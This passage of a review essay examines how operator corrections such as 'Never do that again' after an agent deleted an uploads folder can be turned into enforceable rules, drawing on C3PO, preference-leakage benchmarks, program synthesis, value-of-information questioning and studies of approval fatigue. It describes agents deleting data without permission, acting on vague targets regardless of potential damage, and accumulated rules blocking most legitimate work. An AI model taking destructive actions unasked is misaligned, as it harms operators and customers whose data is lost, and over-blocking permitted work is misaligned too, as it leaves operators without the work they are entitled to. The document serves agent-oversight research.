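Near-scope examples are the most useful for finding overgeneralization. A check that refused every command containing the word "uploads" would handle the other two rows correctly but wrongly refuse the search command.

C3PO then trains the model to minimize a loss with three terms:

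`L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ1 · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ2 · L_SFT(near-scope)`

The in-scope term teaches the new behavior. For each in-scope prompt x, the original model writes an ordinary answer y⁻ and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives y⁺. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers, assigns each pair this loss:

`−log σ( log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )`

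Here `π(y|x)` is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, `π₀` is the same probability for the original model, and `σ` is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely and the ordinary answer less likely than under the original model.

The out-of-scope term preserves the old behavior on unrelated prompts. It is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, `−log π(y|x)`, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Here y is the original model's own answer, so the loss rises when the model in training becomes less likely to give that answer. The near-scope term does the same for near-scope prompts. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how strongly training resists change in each group.

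Stephan and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Mistral-7B, with 100 pieces of feedback. They had written half of these themselves, and GPT-4 had written the rest. One score measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and another measured how much its behavior changed where the feedback did not apply:

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change where it does not apply (lower is better) |
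|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but have the model first reason about whether the feedback applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Train with the in-scope term only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The paper's summary reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization. The averages in the table show a larger drop, from 0.503 with plain prompting to 0.150, but adherence was somewhat weaker. Training with the in-scope term alone did not limit overgeneralization, so the near-scope and out-of-scope terms must be responsible for the improvement. Asking the model to reason first made it more cautious everywhere, including where the feedback applied.

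C3PO limits how far feedback spreads, but it relies on GPT-4 to set the limit. That works when the feedback states its scope, as the sentence about Python questions does, but "Never do that again" leaves the scope open. If GPT-4 interpreted it as D when the operator meant B, C3PO would train the model to follow D. Each correction also needs its own training run, although adding together the weight changes from two runs worked about as well as using each alone. A retrained model can still propose the forbidden command, and nothing in C3PO would block it.

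### What newer models do with remembered preferences

Today's agents mostly store corrections as text and leave the model unchanged. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from verbal feedback, sorts methods by when the feedback takes effect. Training on feedback affects all future interactions, while feedback that the model only reads affects a single episode unless the agent saves it to memory. A bad note in memory can then cause the same mistake each time the agent reads it.

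Memory also makes models apply information about a user too freely. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without memory systems on conversations likely to trigger this error, and memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%. More elaborate systems tended to do worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval of past messages, and 40.5 with the MemU system. The benchmark also penalizes repetition and flattery, so not all of the drop comes from applying information too freely. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model.

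More recent models have the same problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations with the same stored user preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation per pair. The researchers tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs and handled both situations correctly in only 3.6% to 18.3%.

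One of the invented users drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In one version, the user's wristband holds only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when it was given four replies to pick from. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

That gap was typical. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66.4% of the pairs when choosing a reply and in 9.3% when writing one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lu and colleagues had another language model judge the written answers, scored them differently, and excluded those that hedged between both options. Even so, the difference is too large to come from scoring alone.

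Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%. But on the multiple-choice version, it made seven of the eight models use the preference less often where it applied, much as reasoning first had done in the C3PO experiments. Filtering memories by topic helped even less, since a relevance filter classified the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of the pairs. "Never delete files without asking" is likewise relevant to every deletion, including those the operator does not want to be asked about.

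*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers asked open-weight models to label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" for a given context. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should have suppressed. When it wrote a response instead, a judge rated the leakage of those same preferences into the response 9.44 out of 10. The researchers then had models state their decisions before answering, and the decisions got worse. Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled 84% of such preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to answer afterwards. In a separate test of another model, a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference to the leakage.

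To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues computed a score for each decision:

`s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)`

The probabilities are those the model gives to the two labels. Telling the models to write an answer afterwards raised the scores of all preferences, but those that belonged in the answer still tended to score higher than those that did not. So the models could still distinguish the two kinds of preference but had become too ready to apply both. The researchers estimated a constant on separate data and subtracted it from every score, which reduced the leakage and mostly kept the preferences that belonged.

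These experiments concern tastes and personal details, not bans on deleting files, and Jang's models are fairly small. But they suggest that the model doing the task is poorly placed to decide how far a correction reaches. A separate model call that checks only whether the rule covers the proposed action would avoid the condition under which decisions got worse. This call could also be used for a semantic check, in which a language model judges whether an action complies with a rule before the harness runs it. The check can still get the rule's scope wrong if the stored rule doesn't specify it.

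## Finding the rule from examples and counterexamples

When a correction leaves its scope unclear, more examples can help settle it. The correction already supplies one example of a forbidden action, the command that deleted the uploads, along with the sentence "Never do that again." The task is to find a rule that fits both. *Multi-modal Program Inference*, a paper about generating code from examples and natural language, describes examples as precise but incomplete and natural language as ambiguous but more complete. Program synthesis researchers have worked on problems of this kind for decades, usually looking for programs rather than rules.

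### Which rules still fit

The hypothesis space is the set of rules that a search considers. It can be a list, such as readings A to E, or a template with slots to fill:

> The harness shall [refuse / hold for approval] any [deletion of / irreversible action on] [the uploads folder / files the agent did not create / any file / anything at all].

This template produces 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rules, including B, C, D and E. The version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's work on machine learning, is the part of the hypothesis space that agrees with every example so far. All five readings agree with the incident, so they all remain in the version space.

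A search over every conceivable rule could never generalize beyond the actions the operator has judged. A rule can block or allow each of 11 actions, the original command and the ten later actions from the previous section, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible rules. The incident eliminates the half that would have allowed the original command. Of the remaining 1,024, 512 block emptying the cache and 512 allow it, and the rules split equally on each of the other nine actions too. Even if the operator judged nine of the ten later actions, two rules would remain, one that blocks the tenth and one that allows it.

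A search needs a bias to generalize beyond the actions the operator has judged. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, use "inductive bias" for both a restriction to certain rules and a strategy for searching among them. Considering only rules A to E is a restriction, and trying shorter rules first is a strategy. The search also needs examples of allowed actions, because a rule that blocks everything fits every example of a forbidden one.

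### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, comes from a system called Sketch, in which a programmer writes a program with gaps and software fills them in. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes the procedure:

1. Start with every possible way of filling the gaps, and one random input.
2. Eliminate the candidates that fail on the latest input. If none are left, report that there is no solution.
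3. Pick any remaining candidate.
4. Search for an input on which this candidate fails. If there is none, return the candidate. Otherwise, take the new input back to step 2.

The input found in step 4 is the counterexample. Suppose the operator means D and the software tries the readings in alphabetical order. It first proposes A, and the counterexample is `find /srv/app/uploads -delete`, which deletes the same files with a different command. It then proposes B, and the counterexample is deleting the customer exports. When it proposes C, the counterexample is deleting the agent's own temporary files, which this operator wants to approve first. This last example also eliminates E, because the agent can write those files again, so only D is left.

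The search took three counterexamples, but the one about temporary files would have been enough, since only D protects them. Jha and Seshia relate the number of counterexamples to the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples with which a teacher who knows the right answer can always identify it. The teaching dimension of the five readings is two, because B and C each need two examples, while A, D and E each need one. For instance, an operator who means E only has to add that the agent must not drop a database table without being asked.

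A counterexample is more useful when it comes with the correct result, because it then specifies what the program should do and not only one thing it should avoid (Le Goues, 2020, *Lecture Notes*). Likewise, an operator who says "archive the uploads instead" would give the agent more information than one who says "never do that".

Solar-Lezama's method relies on a few inputs being enough, provided they cover the common case and the awkward ones. For a program that removes an item from a list, these might be an item in the middle, the first item, the last one and the only one. According to the Sketch project's page *Program Synthesis*, one ordinary input eliminates about 90% of the wrong candidates. The method did worst on a program that adds two small numbers by looking up the answer in a table that starts out blank. Each example revealed one entry, so the search needed as many rounds as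 there were possible inputs. Software would learn a list of forbidden commands just as slowly, because it can't infer from one forbidden command whether another is forbidden.

CEGIS is hard to apply to corrections because of step 4. Sketch tests each candidate against a specification the programmer has written, but an operator who had written one would not need the search. Without a specification, counterexamples may come only from accidents. For example, the agent would have to delete the exports before anybody found out that B was too narrow. Starting with the strictest rule is safer because its counterexamples are needless refusals.

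### Asking about actions on which the rules disagree

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, developed a method that suits this situation better. One of their applications was working out what deliberately obscured malware does, where checking a candidate against a full specification is difficult. As Jha and Seshia describe it, the method needs somebody or something that can give the right answer for a single input:

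1. Find a candidate that agrees with all the examples.
2. Look for a second candidate that also agrees with them but treats some other input differently. This is a distinguishing input.
3. Get the right answer for that input and add it to the examples.
4. Repeat until no second candidate exists. Only then check the survivor against the specification, if there is one.

An operator who could not write out a complete rule can often judge a single action. Four actions are enough to separate the five readings. The table gives the answer of an operator who means each one:

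| Would you object if the agent did this without asking? | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder of customer exports | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the uploads with a different command | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete its own temporary files | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drop a database table | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The software asks about the exports first. If the operator would not object, A and B remain, and the question about a different command decides between them. If the operator would object, the next question is about the temporary files. A "yes" leaves only D. A "no" leaves C and E, and the database table decides between those. The operator therefore answers two or three questions. No other set of yes/no questions could guarantee a result in two, because two answers can distinguish at most four rules. (Each question also costs the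 operator time and attention.)

All four questions are about acting without permission, so the answers cannot show whether the operator wants a ban or an approval step. The operator would give the same answers whether the intended rule was "Never delete files the agent did not create" or that rule with "without asking first" added. To distinguish the two, the software would have to ask whether the agent may delete such a file once the operator has approved.

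The method also depends on correct answers. Jha and Seshia assume the answers are always right, but operators make mistakes. An operator who thinks "exports" means a folder of disposable test data will say "no" to the first question, which eliminates C, D and E, and the remaining question cannot bring them back. Jha and Seshia note that ordinary machine learning tolerates some wrong examples by minimizing the total error. Software that turns corrections into rules could similarly rank the rules by how many answers they contradict, and ask again before discarding a rule because of a single answer.

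### Using the operator's sentence

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, combined distinguishing inputs with a sentence from the user. With their system, LTLTalk, a user teaches tasks to a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up colored shapes. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and steers the robot through it once. LTLTalk then searches for a matching formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

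One demonstration fits far too many formulas, including one that is always true. LTLTalk therefore assumes that people demonstrate no more than they need to, so stopping any earlier would have left the task unfinished. It uses every shortened version of the demonstration as a negative example. A constraint solver then finds five formulas that agree with all the examples, preferring short ones and those whose terms overlap with the command's words.

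The candidates for the red item included taking one red item, taking one item of any color, and taking every red item. LTLTalk showed the user a robot picking up a green triangle, and the user rejected it, which eliminated "any color". Next it showed the robot taking one of two red items, and the user accepted it, which eliminated "every red item". The system builds each scene from the two best-ranked formulas and keeps it as simple as possible.

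Gavran and colleagues ran LTLTalk five times on each of ten tasks. It needed an average of 2.4 judgments per task and kept the user waiting for less than ten seconds in total. They also tested what each part contributed:

| Version | Runs that found the right formula |
|---|---|
| Full system | 38 of 50 |
| No judgments from the user, only the top-ranked formula | 15 of 50 |
| No help from the wording of the command | 9 of 50 |
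| No shortened demonstrations as negative examples | 16 of 50 |

The sentence mattered most, which is a problem for short corrections. "Never do that again" contains no word for files, folders or deletion, so a system like LTLTalk would have almost nothing to match. A fuller sentence should reduce the number of examples needed. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that adding language to expert demonstrations let their system learn formal task descriptions from much less data.

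In the running example, the agent listed folders before it deleted anything, and the operator did not complain about the listing. As with the shortened demonstrations, software could count those earlier commands as allowed. This is weak evidence, though, because the operator may have seen only the result.

### Choosing among too many candidates

A language model can turn accumulated corrections into more rules than anybody would want to enforce. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in prompts for repeated tasks, such as explaining to customers why they might like a film. Developers tend to fix errors in these tasks by adding sentences to the prompt, for example "Don't reference race in your answer", and these edits are much like corrections. SPADE has GPT-4 describe what each edit in the prompt's history requires, then write checks for it in Python. Some checks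 are programmatic, and others are semantic checks that put a question to a language model. GPT-4 may write several checks for a vague edit. For "concise", it could write a sentence limit, a word limit and a question to a model.

A handful of prompt versions can produce more than 50 checks. Shankar and colleagues first tried keeping them all, but at least one check failed every output, so the full set rejected everything. SPADE therefore uses a small sample of outputs, about 75 per task, that people have labelled good or bad, and solves this problem:

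`minimize |F′|  subject to  coverage(F′) ≥ α  and  FFR(F′) ≤ τ`

F′ is the set of checks to keep. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of bad outputs that at least one check flags. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check flags. Shankar and colleagues required coverage of at least 60% and an FFR of at most 25%.

The smallest set of checks that meets these limits catches only the kinds of failure in the sample. It would drop a valid length check if every sampled output was short enough. A second version of SPADE therefore minimizes `|F′| + |G|`, where F′ contains the kept checks and G contains the dropped checks that could catch something the kept ones would miss. GPT-4 judges which checks make others redundant, and 82% of the redundancies it reported were real.

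Shankar and colleagues compared this version with a simple filter that tested each check separately. Averaged over nine tasks, SPADE kept 42% of the checks and wrongly flagged 10% of the good outputs, while the simple filter kept 56% and wrongly flagged 32%. The difference was largest for a service that suggests outfits. There, 67 checks passed the simple filter individually, but together they flagged 88% of the good outputs. SPADE reduced this to 22%, though the share of bad outputs caught also fell, from 97% to 62%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers scored the checks on the same examples they had used to select them. Still, if every correction becomes a constraint, dozens of rules that each seem reasonable could together stop most of an agent's work, because their small errors add up.

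Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, choose among rules with a different criterion, called minimum description length. It favors the theory that gives the shortest combined description of itself and of the data. Their system collects traces of failed tasks, and a language model compares each one with a correct trace and proposes an if-then rule. The rule survives if adding it to the prompt improves the agent's result on the same task. The system then deletes rules, or widens them from one tool to a category of tools, as long as this lowers the following total:

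`MDL(H) = α · Σ ℓ(r) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]`

H is the set of rules, `ℓ(r)` is the length of rule r in a fixed vocabulary, and α sets how much length matters. The agent failed n tasks, and the rules correct k of them. The first part of the formula favors fewer and shorter rules. The second is meant to favor rules that correct more failures, but it does so only when k is more than half of n. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing minimizes this part just as correcting every failure does, and they rely on starting with rules that already perform well.

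They tested the method on two benchmarks of tool use, ToolHop and BFCL. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, got right:

| Rules in the prompt | ToolHop, random tasks | ToolHop, unseen tools | BFCL, random tasks | BFCL, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Drawn from all candidates (72 for ToolHop, 151 for BFCL) | 27.6 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
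| Drawn from those left after selection (67 and 121) | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

Having a language model merge the candidates worked less well, scoring 27.5% and 52.1% on the random tasks, which is no better than leaving them unmerged. Rules learned from Llama's failures mostly helped other models too, although GPT-4o's score on ToolHop fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

RIMRULE would need changes before it could handle corrections. It learns from correct traces, which operators rarely supply. Its scoring formula also counts only failures, so it doesn't penalize a rule that breaks tasks the agent used to get right. "Never delete anything" would score well because it is short and would have prevented the incident. The system also only adds its rules to the prompt, so they are guidance rather than enforced constraints.

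### When the right rule is not among the candidates

Every method in this section can return the right rule only if its search considers that rule. Otherwise, the search may run out of candidates, which reveals the problem, or it may return a wrong rule with no sign of the error.

The operator whose judgments filled the ten-action table in the previous section is an example of both. This operator would object to the agent deleting the exports or dropping a database table, but not to it deleting its own temporary files. These three truthful answers leave only E. But E also holds up routine notices to customers, which this operator is happy for the agent to send. Nobody discovers the mistake until the harness stops a notice and the operator complains. That complaint eliminates E too, so the version space is empty.

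When the version space is empty, the right rule may be missing from the candidates or the operator may have answered a question wrongly, and the software cannot tell which. It should then check with the operator or propose new candidates that fit all the answers. It should not relax the rules until one of the original five fits again, because that would hide the problem.

LTLTalk's failures show that a larger hypothesis space is sometimes not enough to find the right formula. Ten of its 12 unsuccessful runs came from two tasks whose formulas were longer than the system's limit. One task was "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)". When Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, LTLTalk solved the other task but still got this one wrong. It chose a shorter formula that required the robot to take the items in that order, as it had in the demonstration. The right formula was now in the hypothesis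 space, but not among the five candidates the system compared. A second demonstration solved the problem.

A language model that writes the candidate rules can also leave out the right one. When prompts told a chatbot to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote checks for SPADE that searched the answer for phrases such as "unrelated", though an answer can contain unrelated ideas without using the word. If every candidate is wrong, no selection method can find the right rule. Newer models will probably make this particular mistake less often, but software can guard against the general problem by letting the operator answer "none of these" and by testing the surviving rule on actions that weren't used to choose it. Testing E on a routine notice to customers would have revealed its flaw before the harness enforced it.

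A search can miss the right rule because the software lacks the facts to apply it. "Never destroy data that nobody could restore" fits all ten of the operator's judgments, but a search limited to the trace could not evaluate it. Somebody would first have to give the software a list of backups and keep it up to date.

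## When to ask the operator, and what

Two or three well-chosen questions can separate readings A to E, but every question interrupts the operator, and an agent that asks about everything saves its operator little work. If it never asks, it has to guess which reading the operator meant. Before asking, the agent has to weigh the trouble an answer could save against the disruption to the operator.

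### The value of a question

Decision theorists worked out this comparison in the 1960s and called it the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. Written in terms of losses, the net value of a question q is:

`net value(q) = L(now) − L(after q) − c`

`L(now)` is the expected loss if the agent takes the best action given its current beliefs. `L(after q)` is the expected loss if it hears the answer to question q before choosing, averaged over the answers it might get. The burden on the operator of reading and answering is c, so the question's net value is `L(now) - L(after q) - c`. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question isn't worth asking, however much the agent would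 learn from it.

Suppose the agent in the running example is about to delete its own temporary files. The software assigns a probability of 0.6 to reading D, which forbids this without approval, and 0.4 to reading C, which allows it. The penalty is 50 for a wrong deletion, 2 for a wrong block, and 1 for asking the operator which reading is right. These numbers are invented, but the order of the penalties is plausible.

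| Choice | Cost if the operator meant D | Cost if the operator meant C | Expected cost, one deletion | Expected cost, ten deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 50 | 0 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 300 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 8 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the case comes up only once, the harness should block the deletion without asking, because the answer would save 0.8, less than the loss of 1 from asking the question. If it comes up ten times, the answer saves 8 for the same loss of 1, so the harness should ask. Asking is already worthwhile with two deletions. Questions about corrections are therefore more useful than questions about most one-off tasks, since the answer shapes a rule that will apply repeatedly.

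The example also shows why uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. For a single deletion, asking is the best choice only if the probability of D is between 0.02 and 0.5. For ten deletions, the range widens to between 0.002 and 0.95. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would ignore the harm and the number of repetitions.

Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the quantities. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how the user would answer in each case. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10, it scored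 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

The table leaves out the operator's option to object afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to the calculation. Including it favors blocking in the running example, because an operator who sees a needless refusal can lift it, but an objection can't restore a deleted file. In one of the paper's experiments, with a small Llama model, its system REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers.

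They also tested REVOIR on household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question that helps only when combined with another.

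### Whether agents ask about what matters

Agents that rely on their own judgment seem to consider how unclear an instruction is but not how much harm a mistake would do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, mostly running on small models, on 69 families of software maintenance tasks, many of them deletions. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. But they acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread irreversibly through a shared system, even though that difference in damage would decide whether to ask in the calculation above.

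Agents guessed badly when the target was vague. Among the runs in which an agent acted, the share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option.

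In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and could calculate which questions were worth asking. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which an operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. A solver computes how much each fact affects the best plan. Many of the important facts have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

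The agents barely distinguished the two kinds of fact. Before submitting a plan, the three models that asked questions regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The four models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the agents received every fact at the start. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

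The timing of questions also matters. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured 1,131 pieces of information in 300 programming and database tasks. Models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask for what was missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database first, and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks the operator all its questions right after a correction would probably miss the awkward cases too, because it meets them only while working.

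Simply telling an agent to ask more questions is unlikely to help. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, a permissive instruction made agents ask more on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks, while a conservative instruction suppressed questions on both. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operating computers for simulated users asked 609 questions, of which 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated and only 24% concerned one the user had left out. Training looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, even in the domain it hadn't trained on.

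Most of these tests use a language model as the operator, which makes asking look easier than it is. People often leave out the fact the agent needs, as in "Never do that again." Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies lacked the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator.

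### A case, a rule or an open question

A question about a correction can take three forms:

| Form | Example | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete case | "May I delete the temporary folder I created an hour ago without asking you?" | A verdict on one action, which the software still has to generalize |
| Proposed rule | "Should I ask before deleting any file, including my own temporary files?" | A verdict on a whole class of actions, if the operator has thought of all of them |
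| Open question | "What went wrong when I deleted those folders?" | Possibly a fact no candidate rule mentions, such as the missing backup |

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared similar forms of questioning, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They recruited 388 people and asked about which articles a person wants to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes. One group judged concrete cases that the model invented, another answered yes/no questions, and a third answered open questions. The yes/no questions often came close to proposing a rule, for example whether to allow addresses with subdomains. A comparison group wrote down their preferences without any questions from the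 model. Everybody then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their verdicts from what they had told it.

No form was best in all three subjects. Yes/no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three, though not always by a statistically significant margin. For email addresses, the subject most like a software constraint, only the concrete cases were significantly better than asking nothing. People tended to find judging cases and answering yes/no questions less demanding than writing a description. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people per subject, and newer models may ask better questions.

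Open questions are useful only if they are about something specific. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists "Can you provide more details?" as a typical failure because it doesn't identify what is missing. "What was wrong with deleting those two folders?" at least refers to a particular event.

The forms can also be combined. An agent could propose reading D along with one of its less obvious consequences: "I'll ask before deleting any file, including when I empty the cache every night. Is that what you want?" An operator who would have approved the rule on its own may well object to being asked every night, and so rule out D before the harness enforces it.

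### Whether the operator has a settled preference

The calculation so far assumes that the operator already knows the answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects which preference they form. In the best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If operators do the same, asking them about a rule may produce a different answer than asking them about a case, and neither answer need be the "real" one.

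Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw something similar when people wrote checks for a language model's output. They gave nine experienced developers EvalGen, a tool that builds on SPADE, to check how well a model extracted well-known people and organizations from tweets. The developers chose criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen produced checks that fitted their grades.

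The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some developers added criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one developer said about whether to accept names taken from hashtags.

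One possible reply is that verdicts on concrete cases are steadier than abstract rules, so the software should collect verdicts and work out the rule itself. Li and colleagues' experiment offers some support. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overrated the rules they had written. They rated how well their descriptions of their reading tastes covered what mattered at 5.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the question about stolen bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. The verdicts hardly depended on the method. People whom GPT-4 had questioned said "yes" to each test case about as often as people who had written a description, although this compares groups, so individual changes could have cancelled out.

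Shankar and colleagues' study counts against the reply, because the verdicts drifted too. Several developers went back to change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with previous grades. Neither study had people judge the same cases again after a delay, which would be the direct test. The two studies support only the weaker claim that cases expose mistakes in a rule that its author can't see by reading it.

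Questions are still useful when the operator's preference is unsettled, but less so. In the earlier example, one question replaced ten blocks because the answer held for all ten deletions. If the operator's view is likely to change after two deletions, the answer saves 1.6 instead of 8. The software should keep the cases behind each answer, so an operator who changes the rule can see which earlier verdicts the new version contradicts.

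### Approval fatigue

Under reading D or E, the harness has to request approval every time the rule applies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where people who see many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was arguing for that classifier as the new default, and the testers' own files were not at risk, so operators may refuse more of these commands on their own servers.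 The decline within sessions is still consistent with fatigue.

Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that people review a plan more carefully than a command late in a long series. However, a high approval rate for commands is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

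Part of the problem is that some requests tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, approves whatever code the script contains. A request under reading D should therefore list the folders the agent would delete and state whether a backup exists, if the harness can find out.

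Careless answers can make a question worthless. Suppose the operator is wrong 5% of the time when asked whether the agent may delete its temporary files. After a "yes", the probability that the operator really meant D is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38), or about 7%. Deleting has an expected loss of about 3.7 and blocking about 1.9, so the harness should block the deletion whichever answer the operator gives. Even over ten deletions, the question is worth asking only if the operator errs less than about 2.3% of the time.

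For the same reason, software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the operator wants a looser rule, such as C instead of D. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

Fewer requests should help, but it matters which ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each request in a session made the next approval more likely. Under a policy that required the agent to ask only about amounts and new payees, 31% of attacks still succeeded, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. The fatigue effect was assumed, so the exact figures mean little. In the running example, an operator who means D could reasonably exempt the agent's own temporary files from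 approval. Exempting every folder below a certain size would also reduce requests, but it could let the agent delete a small folder of customer files that has no backup.

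## Which rules can be enforced

An operator can answer every question and still end up with a rule that no harness can enforce. The operator in the running example wants customers to keep their files, but a harness can only run or refuse tool calls. Somebody therefore has to write a rule about tool calls instead, and check that following it would produce the outcome the operator wants.

### From a wish to a rule about actions

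Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked out how to do this for software that controls machinery. In their terms, a requirement states what the customer wants to be true in the world, and a specification states what the software does at its boundary with the world. Facts that hold whatever the software does connect the two:

`specification + facts about the world ⇒ requirement`

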